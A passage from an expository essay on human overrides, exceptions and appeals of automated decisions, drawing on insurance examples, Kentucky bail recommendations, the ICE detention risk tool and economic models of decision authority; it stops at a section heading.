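# Human override and appeal of automated decisions: who controls them, how well they work and whom they serve

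## What overrides, exceptions and appeals are

Organisations use computer systems to make or shape decisions about people, such as whether a defendant goes home before trial, how long an insurer pays for a hospital bed, who gets a job interview, or whether a post stays online. Software may make such an automated decision alone, or a person may make it using a score or recommendation from the software. In both cases, the organisation usually keeps some means for a human to change the result. An override occurs when someone inside the organisation, or an official such as a judge, changes the system's result on their own authority. An exception is a case that leaves the normal automated route because the rule does not settle it or someone has asked for different treatment. An appeal is a request by the affected person, or someone acting for them, to reconsider a decision.

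People often call overrides, exceptions and appeals "human review", but the three can differ greatly in who starts the process, when it happens and who decides.

| | Who starts it | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A reviewer (the human who checks the system's result) or an official | Usually before the result takes effect, sometimes after | The same reviewer or official |
| Exception | The system, an employee or the affected person | Usually before the normal route has produced a result | Whoever the organisation has put in charge of such cases |
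| Appeal | The affected person or a representative | After an adverse decision | Someone at the organisation, or an outside body such as a court |

### One insurance request, three ways

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman has had a hip operation, and her doctor asks her health insurer to pay for 21 days in a rehabilitation centre. The insurer's software compares her with past patients and predicts that she will be fit to go home after 14 days. A company rule turns this prediction into a proposal to pay for 14 days and refuse the other seven. A nurse who works for the insurer must confirm or change the proposal.

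The nurse reads in the doctor's letter that the patient lives alone on the third floor of a building with no lift. The software has no field for stairs, so she changes 14 to 21. This is an override because she started it, before any letter went out, and decided it herself.

Suppose instead that the patient also has a rare bone disease. The software stops when a diagnosis is not on its list, and the file goes to the insurer's medical director. This case is an exception. The software has not yet produced a result, so nobody has changed one. The patient's doctor could also have got the case to the director by writing in advance to ask the insurer to waive its usual limit.

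Or suppose the nurse confirms 14 days, the refusal arrives in the post, and the patient's daughter writes to ask the insurer to look again. Her letter is an appeal. If a doctor at the insurer then grants the full 21 days, an employee has again changed a result, but it would be confusing to call this an override, because the refusal would have stood if the family hadn't asked.

"Exception" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, Strong and Miller (1995) studied order processing at a large company and defined exceptions as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. They meant the term to be broader than "errors" and to include bad or missing data, requests to depart from standard procedure, and situations that the system's builders did not foresee.

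Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, use "exception" to mean a person whom a rule drawn from data fits badly through no fault of their own. Such a person won't necessarily be treated as an exception. If an organisation could tell in advance who its exceptions were, they argue, it could simply correct the rule for those people. The patient on the third floor is an exception of this sort. The fact that matters about her is not in the data, so the model groups her with patients who live on the ground floor, and her request is handled in the normal way unless somebody notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that systems will hand unusual cases to a human among common false assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Systems may not do so, even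 at high levels of uncertainty, if their designers built no mechanism for it.

Cen and Raghavan add that a person who claims to be an exception does not have to prove that the rule produced an error in their case. A request for an exception therefore differs from most appeals. The patient's daughter will probably say that the insurer made a mistake, whereas someone asking for an exception can concede that the software applied the rule correctly and still say that the rule should not govern their case.

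### Prediction, recommendation and decision

In the insurance case, "14 days" was a prediction, "pay for 14, refuse the rest" was a recommendation, and the insurer gave its decision in the letter to the patient. The same prediction would have supported other recommendations, such as paying for the predicted stay plus a week's margin. No amount of data on past patients could settle whether to add that margin, because the choice depends on who should bear the cost when a prediction is wrong.

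Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, sets out a range of four arrangements. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

1. No algorithm. The nurse reads the file and decides.
2. Prediction only. She sees "14 days" and makes of it what she likes.
3. Prediction and recommendation. She sees "14 days" and "refuse days 15 to 21", and confirms or changes the proposal.
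4. The algorithm dictates the outcome. The letter goes out and nobody has read the file.

Strictly speaking, a person can override only a recommendation or a finished decision. If the software only predicts, a nurse who grants 21 days may have doubted the forecast, or may have believed it and thought extra days were worth paying for. The insurer's records will not show which. If the algorithm dictates the outcome, nobody reviews the result before it reaches the patient, who has to rely on exceptions, appeals or somebody's later correction.

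Albright's evidence suggests that adding a recommendation to a prediction can change decisions substantially. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or face rearrest, with no advice attached. A new policy then recommended against money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail, wherever the predicted risk was low or moderate. Lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50%, although the risk calculation had not changed. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

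Her explanation is that if a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a new offence, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but they cannot show what the judges were thinking, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In either case, the people who wrote the recommendation changed who got money bail without making anyone's predictions more accurate.

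### Which way an override goes

An override can go against the person the decision affects. In Kentucky, the recommendations were lenient, so a judge who overrode one set money bail for the defendant. The insurer's nurse has the same authority to cut the 14 days to 10 as to raise them to 21.

The override rate (the share of a system's results that reviewers change) is therefore a poor measure of how well overrides protect people. If a nurse changes 10 results in 100, the changes may have helped all ten patients or harmed them all. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the recommendation determines which way an override can go. For example, a judge who overrides a recommendation of "no money bail" can only be harsher.

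Reviewers also fail to change some results that they should. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the software gave them wrong suggestions. It also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool, an arrangement some scholars call "quasi-automation".

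Agreement alone does not prove bias. If the software is right 95 times in 100, a careful reviewer will usually agree with it. Reviewers may also agree to avoid blame, as the judges in Albright's account do. A nurse who trusts the software too much and a nurse who fears blame will both confirm 14 days, but training in the software's weaknesses can be expected to help only the nurse who trusts it too much.

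### In the loop and on the loop

Policymakers who want a human involved often ask for a "human in the loop". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on the subject. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which excludes public control over whether to use the algorithm. In common usage, a human is "in the loop" if the system needs their input before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but they can choose to step in.

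Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the "in the loop" metaphor to machines that people operate remotely. Sensors send information to the operator, and the operator sends commands back, which forms an actual loop. A decision about an insurance claim forms no such loop, because it does not normally return to the places its data came from. Everyday speech adds to the confusion, since keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase blurs the difference between having information and having control, and that it lets writers and sellers make a system sound safe without describing what the human can do.

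The objection holds up well against examples. A nurse who must click "confirm" on every file is in the loop, even if her manager questions each change she makes. A medical director who can switch the software off for a whole region is merely on the loop and has far more power. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers there had the right to change the category. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them to use it. The advisers' place in the loop was the same in every office. (The words can still matter in law, since EU data protection rules restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing".)

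### From the front desk to the design team

Arguments about who may depart from a rule predate automated decisions. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face and have wide discretion. Lipsky argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with heavy caseloads, in effect become the policy the state carries out. He also thought society was not ready to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

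Such discretion did not always favour the citizen. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, recount how the head of the Dutch student-grant office would see a student arrive by car and conclude that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, they write, the office had computerised and its officers did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a law of 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decision and printed the letter. Clerks could no longer override the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student appealed by lodging a formal objection.

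Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had moved to system designers, who now had to choose how to turn vague legal terms into code for everyone at once. The designers of the student-finance system chose a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Exceptions can also disappear in the move to automation. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this after 1990, when cameras and fixed penalties took over. As a partial remedy, Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which would let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm did not account for.

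The shift has since gone further. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the computer decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Staff handled the rest, which the system had set aside for possible fraud or missing data, so the software also selects which cases staff judge. The paper limits its argument to large agencies that process routine cases in bulk, and a judge setting bail is still much closer to Lipsky's officials. It also cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in automated agencies keep some leeway, though it is less visible.

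### Hard cases

A clerk at the insurer notices that the file gives the patient's age as 47 instead of 74. She corrects it, and the software now proposes 20 days. This is a correction, not an override, because she fixed the facts and accepted the software's new result instead of substituting her own judgment. Strong and Miller would call it an exception, because a person had to step in. On the narrower definition above, it is an exception only if the mistake took the case off its normal route. If the patient finds the mistake after the refusal and asks the insurer to reconsider, she is appealing on the ground of a data error.

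Anyone who can correct data can also falsify it. Strong and Miller mention engineers who learned to enter "incorrect" parameters to get correct results from a computer, and Zouridis and colleagues describe officials who had little discretion left except to manipulate the input until they got the outcome they wanted. A nurse who ticks "complications" to get her patient another week has in effect overridden the system, but the insurer's override rate will not include it.

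Now suppose a manager changes the rule so that the software approves payment for the predicted stay plus three days. Thousands of patients gain, but this isn't an override, because the manager changed the threshold for everyone rather than the result in one case. The override rate may fall if nurses had been adding those days by hand. Rule changes can also hurt people. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped recommending release for the people it detained, its release rate fell by half, according to work by Hausman that Albright cites. The agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* faults Lipsky for giving too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion. A count of overrides also leaves out the changes managers make to the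 rules.

Finally, the daughter appeals, and the insurer passes her letter to a second model, which upholds the refusal. This is still an appeal, because she asked for reconsideration and the insurer carried it out, but the outcome is a new automated decision. Its value to her depends on what the second model does differently. If it uses the same fields and the same rule, it will probably return the same answer, again without taking the stairs into account. If it can process the doctor's letter, it might catch what the nurse missed. The family has lost what Dutch students kept after 1986, an objection that put the file in front of a person. If one of the insurer's doctors signs off the second model's answer, that doctor is reviewing a recommendation, and automation bias can affect the review as it did the nurse's.

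## Formal and real authority to override

A company rule gives the insurer's nurse the right to change 14 days to 21. She may still have little control over how long the patient stays, for instance if she has two minutes per file or a manager who reverses her changes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, the gap between the two comes from differences in information. A boss who hasn't studied the options does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, so the subordinate in effect decides, even though the boss could refuse.

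A nurse who makes the final decision but has not read the file is in the same position as that boss, with the software in the subordinate's role. So it matters what would lead her to read the file.

### Why an organisation might let the human decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds software to the 1997 model. An organisation must choose among several options, and nobody initially knows which is which. The organisation's favourite is worth *B* to it and *βb* to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the organisation. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. At least one option is so bad that both sides would rather do nothing, which is worth 0, than choose at random.

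The software finds the value of every option with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee finds it with probability *e*, but raising *e* takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The organisation announces whether the employee or the software will make the final decision, and the employee then decides how hard to work. The side without decision authority reports what it found, and the other side chooses.

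If the employee makes the final decision, she chooses her favourite option when she has found it and otherwise accepts the software's answer, if there is one. The organisation then gets *eαB + (1 − e)EB* on average. If the software's answer is final, the organisation gets *EB + (1 − E)eαB* on average, because the employee's findings are used only when the software has found nothing.

If she has the last word, a successful search is worth *(1 − Eβ)b* to her, because she would otherwise have got *Eβb* on average from the software's answer. If the software has the last word, a successful search is worth only *(1 − E)b* to her. She therefore works at least as hard when she has the last word, and usually harder. Athey and colleagues say that putting the software in charge risks tempting the human to "fall asleep at the wheel". In both arrangements, she works less as the software gets better.

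Some invented numbers show what this means for the organisation. Let *B* be 100, *b* be 1, *α* be 0.9 and *β* be 0.5, and let effort cost the employee *e²/2*. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Chance that the software finds the answer (*E*) | Employee has the last word: her effort | Value to the organisation | Software has the last word: her effort | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
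| 0 (no software) | 1.00 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 83 | 0.80 | 77.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.50 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 90 | 0.10 | 90.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 95 | 0 | 100 |

When the software succeeds half the time, the organisation does better by giving the employee the last word, although she will sometimes choose what suits her. The software should have the last word only once *E* passes 0.875. (For this cost function the working paper prints a shortcut by which the software should always have it, but the shortcut turns the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

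The middle rows are worse than the top one because the employee relies on the software and searches less. Software that works half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no software. If the organisation could not get *E* close to 1, it would gain by making the software less reliable. Athey and colleagues call software deliberately held back in this way "unreliable AI" when the software still makes the final decision. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which sometimes proposes things the employee particularly dislikes, so that an employee who makes the final decision works harder to have an answer of her own. Both results depend on the employee's effort responding strongly to the software's quality. If it responds weakly, better software benefits the organisation, which either keeps the human in charge with improving tools ("augmentation AI") or, when the software is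 good enough, lets it decide ("replacement AI").

This theory has no data behind it, and I would not expect many managers to sabotage their own software because of it. Its more useful claim, about effort, is that a right to decide also motivates the person who holds it to find things out. The model leaves out the patient. A good decision is defined as one the organisation values, so an insurer could use the same reasoning to get its nurses to search harder for grounds to refuse.

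### When it pays to open the file

The employee in the model gets her way whenever she has the last word and has studied the matter, but real reviewers in that position are often overruled. Suppose the nurse suspects that the software has got a file wrong. A right result is worth 10 to her, the effort of studying the file counts as 3 against that, and if she then overrides the software, the override stands with probability *p*. Her expected net gain from studying the file is *10p − 3*, so she will do it only if *p* is above 0.3. If her manager lets one override in four stand, she will confirm the 14 days without studying the file.

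The nurse still has the formal authority to override the software, but she has stopped using it. The insurer's records will therefore show that she agrees with the software and that her manager hardly ever reverses her. A low count of reversed overrides can mean that managers trust their reviewers or that the reviewers have given up on overriding.

The nurse has less reason to study a file if she cannot tell which ones are wrong. If half of them are, her expected net gain from studying one is *10 × 0.5 × p − 3*, so *p* must be above 0.6 to make it worthwhile. If a quarter are wrong, the expected gain before subtracting the effort is at most 2.5, which is less than the 3 that studying takes, so she should not study the file even if every override stood. An organisation that wants people to check mostly accurate software has to make checking easier or point reviewers towards the doubtful cases.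 Some nurses will read everything anyway out of conscience, which in this example means that they value a right result at more than 10.

### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people while the government tries to deport them. In 2012 its parent department adopted a "risk classification assessment" to help decide whom to detain. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, the department wanted the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or be dangerous. An officer entered the facts, and the software scored both risks, then recommended an outcome or referred the case to a supervisor. Officers and supervisors could override the recommendation.

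The department's inspector general examined the results in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (DHS OIG, 2015). Officers had to ask each person up to 178 questions, which added 15 to 30 minutes to an interview, and at least two levels of review followed. Officers overrode the tool in 21.9% of 228,095 decisions between July 2012 and December 2013. The total includes 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation, and excluding them raises the override rate to about 27%.

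The same report counts final decisions by recommendation, which shows where the overrides came from:

| The tool's recommendation | Cases | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 2% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 64,892 | 72% |
| Release under supervision | 1,558 | 33% |

Bond is money paid to free a detained person while the case continues. In two-thirds of the cases where the tool recommended bond, ICE detained the person without bond. Overall, 87% of the overrides made the outcome harsher.

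The inspector general called the tool ineffective and asked ICE to measure its performance. ICE replied that it already did, and that the override rate had fallen to 7.6% between January and August 2014. The rate fell because ICE had adjusted the scoring to bring the recommendations closer to what officers were doing, not because officers had changed their minds about the tool. The inspector general objected that the override rate shows whether recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make".

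In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) attribute these adjustments to a conflict between the administration and its enforcement staff. They obtained records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Political appointees had wanted the tool to nudge officers towards fewer detentions. Many officers already thought the administration too lenient, and some had sued it in 2012 over its enforcement policy. Staff dissented most from findings of low risk. In an early version of the tool, they dissented in about 33% of cases scored as a low security risk and 18% of those scored as high. In a version from 2015–16, the figures were 20% and 2%.

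In a January 2014 memo, headquarters announced changes to bring the tool into line with the agency's priorities and with the decisions officers were actually making. The new scoring gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low security score. Headquarters had formal authority over the tool throughout, but front-line officers had much of the real authority over how much risk justified detention. Although each override changed only one case, almost 50,000 of them together led headquarters to change the recommendations for everybody.

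Koulish and Calvo also found that dissent rose as the 2016 presidential election approached, although the software stayed the same. In late September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Dissent from low-risk scores averaged 26% in the surrounding weeks but reached 53% two days after the announcement. Such a short spike could have other causes, so the slower rise over the months before is better evidence that officers were expressing views about policy as well as about the person in front of them.

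ICE kept narrowing what the tool could recommend. According to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union, NYCLU (2020), the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017. By the inspector general's counts, bond recommendations had accounted for 94% of the early overrides. ICE said it made the 2017 change to align its processes with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The full headline's claim that the tool recommended detention "100% of the time" is an overstatement, because the tool still referred some cases to a supervisor.

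In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated the effect of the 5 June 2017 software change by comparing cases just before that date with cases just after it, a method known as regression discontinuity in time. The people officers processed in early June were probably much like those processed in late May, so a sudden drop in releases at the date would likely be due to the software. Releases, whether outright or on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

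Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, including for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Officers who were judging each person for themselves should have overridden these recommendations far more often than before. Hausman found that they did so only slightly more often, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people.

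On the same day, ICE also changed the risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the fall came from removing the word "release". The data also lack race and nationality, so Hausman could not see whether the change affected some groups more than others. Policy had begun to change before the software did. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a study of the New York City area, found that officers were dissenting from release recommendations from February 2017. A gradual hardening would not produce a sudden drop in June, but it suggests that officers needed little persuading to detain people.

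Overrides towards release stayed rare. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports on a later inspector general's review of fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when ICE released about 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining.

### Kentucky's judges

Two findings from Kentucky seem to conflict. Albright found a 30–40% rise in lenient bail near the cut-off, which suggests that judges respond to recommendations. But Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* that the median Kentucky judge overruled the lenient recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

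Both findings can be true because Albright measured a change, while Stevenson and Doleac measured a level. Near the cut-off, only about 16% of defendants would have avoided money bail without the recommendation. The recommendation raised that share by 30–40%, or 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, so roughly 78 defendants in 100 still faced money bail. Among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient decisions rose by 15 points, from 31% to 46%, which means judges were still overruling more than half of the recommendations.

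Albright's model of blame explains why the movement stops there. A judge who sets no money bail risks blame if the defendant commits a new offence. Money bail may keep someone in jail needlessly, but nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released. Suppose a judge counts setting money bail as a loss of 8 and the blame for a bad release as a loss of 100. For a defendant with a 10% risk of offending, the expected blame is 10, which exceeds 8, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release without money bail reduces the blame for a bad release to 70, the expected blame falls to 7 and the judge follows the recommendation. For a defendant with a 20% risk, the expected blame falls only from 20 to 14, so the judge still overrules the recommendation.

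Judges may instead have learned something from the recommendation. Albright checked this by looking at people with minor charges and no risk factors, since any judge could already see that they were low-risk. Even for them, the share of lenient decisions rose by 14–15 percentage points from a base of 66%, which fits the blame account well.

The state had also asked judges to be much more lenient than they had been. Under the new policy, 90% of all defendants qualified for a lenient recommendation, when only 32% had been getting lenient bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered risk scores below 4, on a scale that runs to 24. The legislature set the cutoff at 14. Much of the overruling in Kentucky reflects the gap between what the legislature wanted and what judges were used to doing, and the state could have avoided most of it by setting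 the cutoff to match existing practice. ICE did something close to that in 2014.

Releases rose less than the bail figures might suggest. According to the American Constitution Society, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Most of these defendants were already being released before the policy, but fewer than a third avoided money bail, so many must have paid it. Sparing these people the payment helps them but doesn't increase the number released.

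Recommendations have had weak effects in other places too. In Virginia, a risk tool that recommended diverting some offenders from prison left the diversion rate almost unchanged, at 33% instead of 34%. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk assessment in a large Texas county cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. Kentucky's 30–40% figure is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, but not a reliable guide to how much another recommendation will change them.

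### What makes an override cheap or expensive

Managers and legislators can change how often a reviewer overrides automated decisions without changing her formal authority, by making overrides more or less burdensome for her.

The default matters most because it determines which choice counts as an override. Before June 2017, ICE officers had to justify a detention in writing if the tool had recommended release, but not if they followed the recommendation. Once the tool stopped recommending release, detention could no longer conflict with such a recommendation, and releasing the same person usually meant an override. ICE had moved the paperwork from detention to release without changing anyone's right to decide. It had already made some detentions quicker in August 2013, when the tool began generating automatic decisions to detain in certain fast-track deportation cases and field offices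 could skip the usual submission and approval.

Some requirements to give reasons are much more demanding than others. A Kentucky judge could override by saying "flight risk" to a court officer by phone, which perhaps explains some of the overruling there. ICE required a written explanation. In the nurse's case, if writing an explanation takes 2 units of effort on top of the 3 for studying the file, she needs a chance of success above 0.5 instead of 0.3 for the effort to be worthwhile.

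Requiring written reasons for overrides may be worth the extra work. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on New York's police, who had to complete more paperwork for each street stop after a procedural change. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband, so they seem to have dropped the weaker stops. Requiring reasons might likewise reduce careless overrides. But if only disagreement requires reasons, the rule will also discourage good overrides, since a nurse who confirms a wrong result writes nothing. The inspector general's later review illustrates this imbalance. It sampled 266 releases that went against a recommendation to detain and found the justification insufficient in 71%, HSToday reports. The criticism of the record-keeping is fair, but officers who read it also learn that releasing someone against a recommendation can lead to an audit.

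Requiring a supervisor's signature as well as the nurse's affects the nurse's *p*. When supervisors reverse overrides, their staff learn that studying a file is wasted effort. A supervisor who usually agrees may have the opposite effect, because two people then share the blame if the override turns out to be wrong.

The risk of blame can make either choice harder for officials. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. She also describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics faulted the prosecutor's office because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Officials are protected from blame when they follow a recommendation and exposed to it when they don't, so whoever writes the recommendation chooses which decisions get that protection.

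Performance targets make discouraging overrides part of routine management. ICE tracked the tool's override rate and presented its fall to 7.6% as a sign of improvement, while conceding in the same reply that some overrides are "even desirable". An agency that treats overrides as a defect can reduce them by improving the tool, building the staff's existing habits into it, or putting pressure on staff, and the override rate doesn't show which it did. An insurer that told its nurses to keep stays close to the predicted length would discourage every override, even when a patient needed a longer stay because they had stairs to climb at home.

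### Whether independence explains the difference

Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override a recommendation to detain. In Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia research, judges overrode 27% of the tool's recommendations against diverting an offender. ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence might explain the pattern.

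Hierarchy can't be the whole explanation, because the same ICE officers, under the same kind of supervision, freely rejected lenient recommendations. In 2013, they mostly refused bond when the tool recommended it. The inspector general's figures are for final decisions, after at least two levels of review, so supervisors evidently let the harsher overrides through. Officers could count on approval for an override to detain someone, but by 2017 they had growing reason to doubt that an override to release someone would stand. Their decisions depended on which overrides their superiors would support, which independent judges don't have to consider for either kind.

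Officers may accept recommendations to detain as much from conviction as from fear. Those who think the tool too lenient have no wish to override such a recommendation, and Koulish and Calvo's figures on low-risk cases suggest that many did think so. Immigration statutes also require ICE to detain certain people, and officers cannot release them whatever the software recommends. Judges could also override more easily than ICE officers, at least in Kentucky.

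The judges were not very independent either. The American Constitution Society counts 29 states that elect their trial judges, and argues that the fear of seeming soft on crime keeps judges from following lenient recommendations. Kentucky judges have no supervisor who can reverse their decisions, but they do answer to voters. Both judges and ICE officers resisted lenient recommendations, and in both jobs a crime committed by someone who was released is far more visible than the detention of someone who would not have committed one.

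Settling the matter would require removing the supervisors' veto in some ICE offices and changing nothing else. Neither Hausman nor Albright could study such a change. I'd guess the result would depend on the year. In 2017, officers might have released a few more people. In 2013, headquarters wanted less detention than its officers did, so officers as independent as judges would probably have detained at least as many people as they did under supervision.

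## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A nurse whose overrides always stand can still leave patients worse off, because she can change right results as well as wrong ones. Suppose the insurer's software gets a share *p* of its cases wrong. Reviewers fix a share *h* of those errors and spoil a share *f* of the correct results. Review then lowers the error rate by

*p·h − (1 − p)·f*

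If an insurer's software gets 8% of 1,000 files wrong, there are 80 errors. Nurses who review the files and fix 40% of those errors correct 32 files, but if they also wrongly change 5% of the 920 correct results, they create 46 new errors. That leaves 94 errors, a rate of 9.4%. The total rises even though the nurses are eight times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one, because there are 11.5 times as many correct results as wrong ones.

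Review fixes as many errors as it introduces when *h/f* equals *(1 − p)/p*, where *h* is the share of errors that reviewers fix, *f* is the share of correct results they spoil and *p* is the software's error rate. That ratio is 11.5 when the software errs in 8% of cases and 49 when it errs in 2%. At the 2% rate, nurses who still fixed 40% of the errors would add more errors than they removed if they spoiled more than about 8 in every 1,000 correct results. The table shows how the nurses, with *h* at 40% and *f* at 5%, would affect the results of software with different error rates.

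| Software's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 8% | 9.4% |
| 2% | 6.1% |

The nurses help if the software is wrong in more than one case in nine, and do harm when it is wrong less often. An insurer that tested its nurses against an early version of the software can't assume that they still help after an upgrade. In practice, the share of errors the nurses correct and the share of correct results they spoil will also change. An upgrade may remove the obvious errors first, leaving those the nurses are least likely to notice. But nurses who come to trust the software will also override it less, and so spoil fewer correct results.

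### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight. Suppose all 32 errors that the nurses fixed were wrongful refusals, and all 46 that they created were payments for unneeded days. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as an unneeded payment, review has prevented 160 units of harm and caused 46. The break-even ratio falls from 11.5 to 2.3, and the nurses' ratio of 8 is well above that. An insurer that cared mainly about its spending would give more weight to the unneeded payments when judging the same 78 overrides.

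The value of *h* also depends on whether the reviewer and the software make mistakes on the same cases. A nurse who would decide 90% of cases correctly on her own could fix most of the software's errors if her own mistakes fell on other cases, but she might fix hardly any if she and the software both relied on the same incomplete form. Errors can also cluster in time. Software that is normally wrong in 2% of cases might be wrong in 25% for a week after a faulty update, which would lower the break-even ratio to 3 for that week. Review that adds errors in ordinary weeks could still be worth keeping if faulty updates are common or severe enough.

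People may disagree about what counts as an error. Kentucky's judges and legislature differed over how much risk justified money bail, so they could disagree about whether an override was a mistake or a correction. A measure of reviewers' accuracy has to separate their skill at judging cases from disagreement about goals.

### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

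A judge may override the software because she wants to release more people or because she thinks it has misjudged who is risky. Angelova and her colleagues isolated the second reason by holding each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the share of those 80 who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected among the 80 whom the software scored as lowest risk. The two shares would be equal if the judge followed the software's ranking and only used a more lenient cut-off. The judge's share would be lower if she ranked defendants better than the software did, and higher if she ranked them worse.

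Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges more or less by chance among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below that score had been released. The findings depend heavily on this extrapolation, because without it the data would fit anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the software. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers.

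On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the software had made the decisions at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the software at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike in its data. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the software did not have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they reacted to unrelated cases. After one of them heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent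 crime while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell. The drop was about 12 percentage points at its largest, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

These judges had little chance to learn more than the software. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. Judges who heard real argument might do better. The comparison also assumes that judges pursue only the goal the law there allows, which is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A judge who quietly spared parents of young children from detention would look less skilled than she was. Angelova and colleagues got similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness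 of the charge, which makes such motives a less likely explanation. Their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several goals.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

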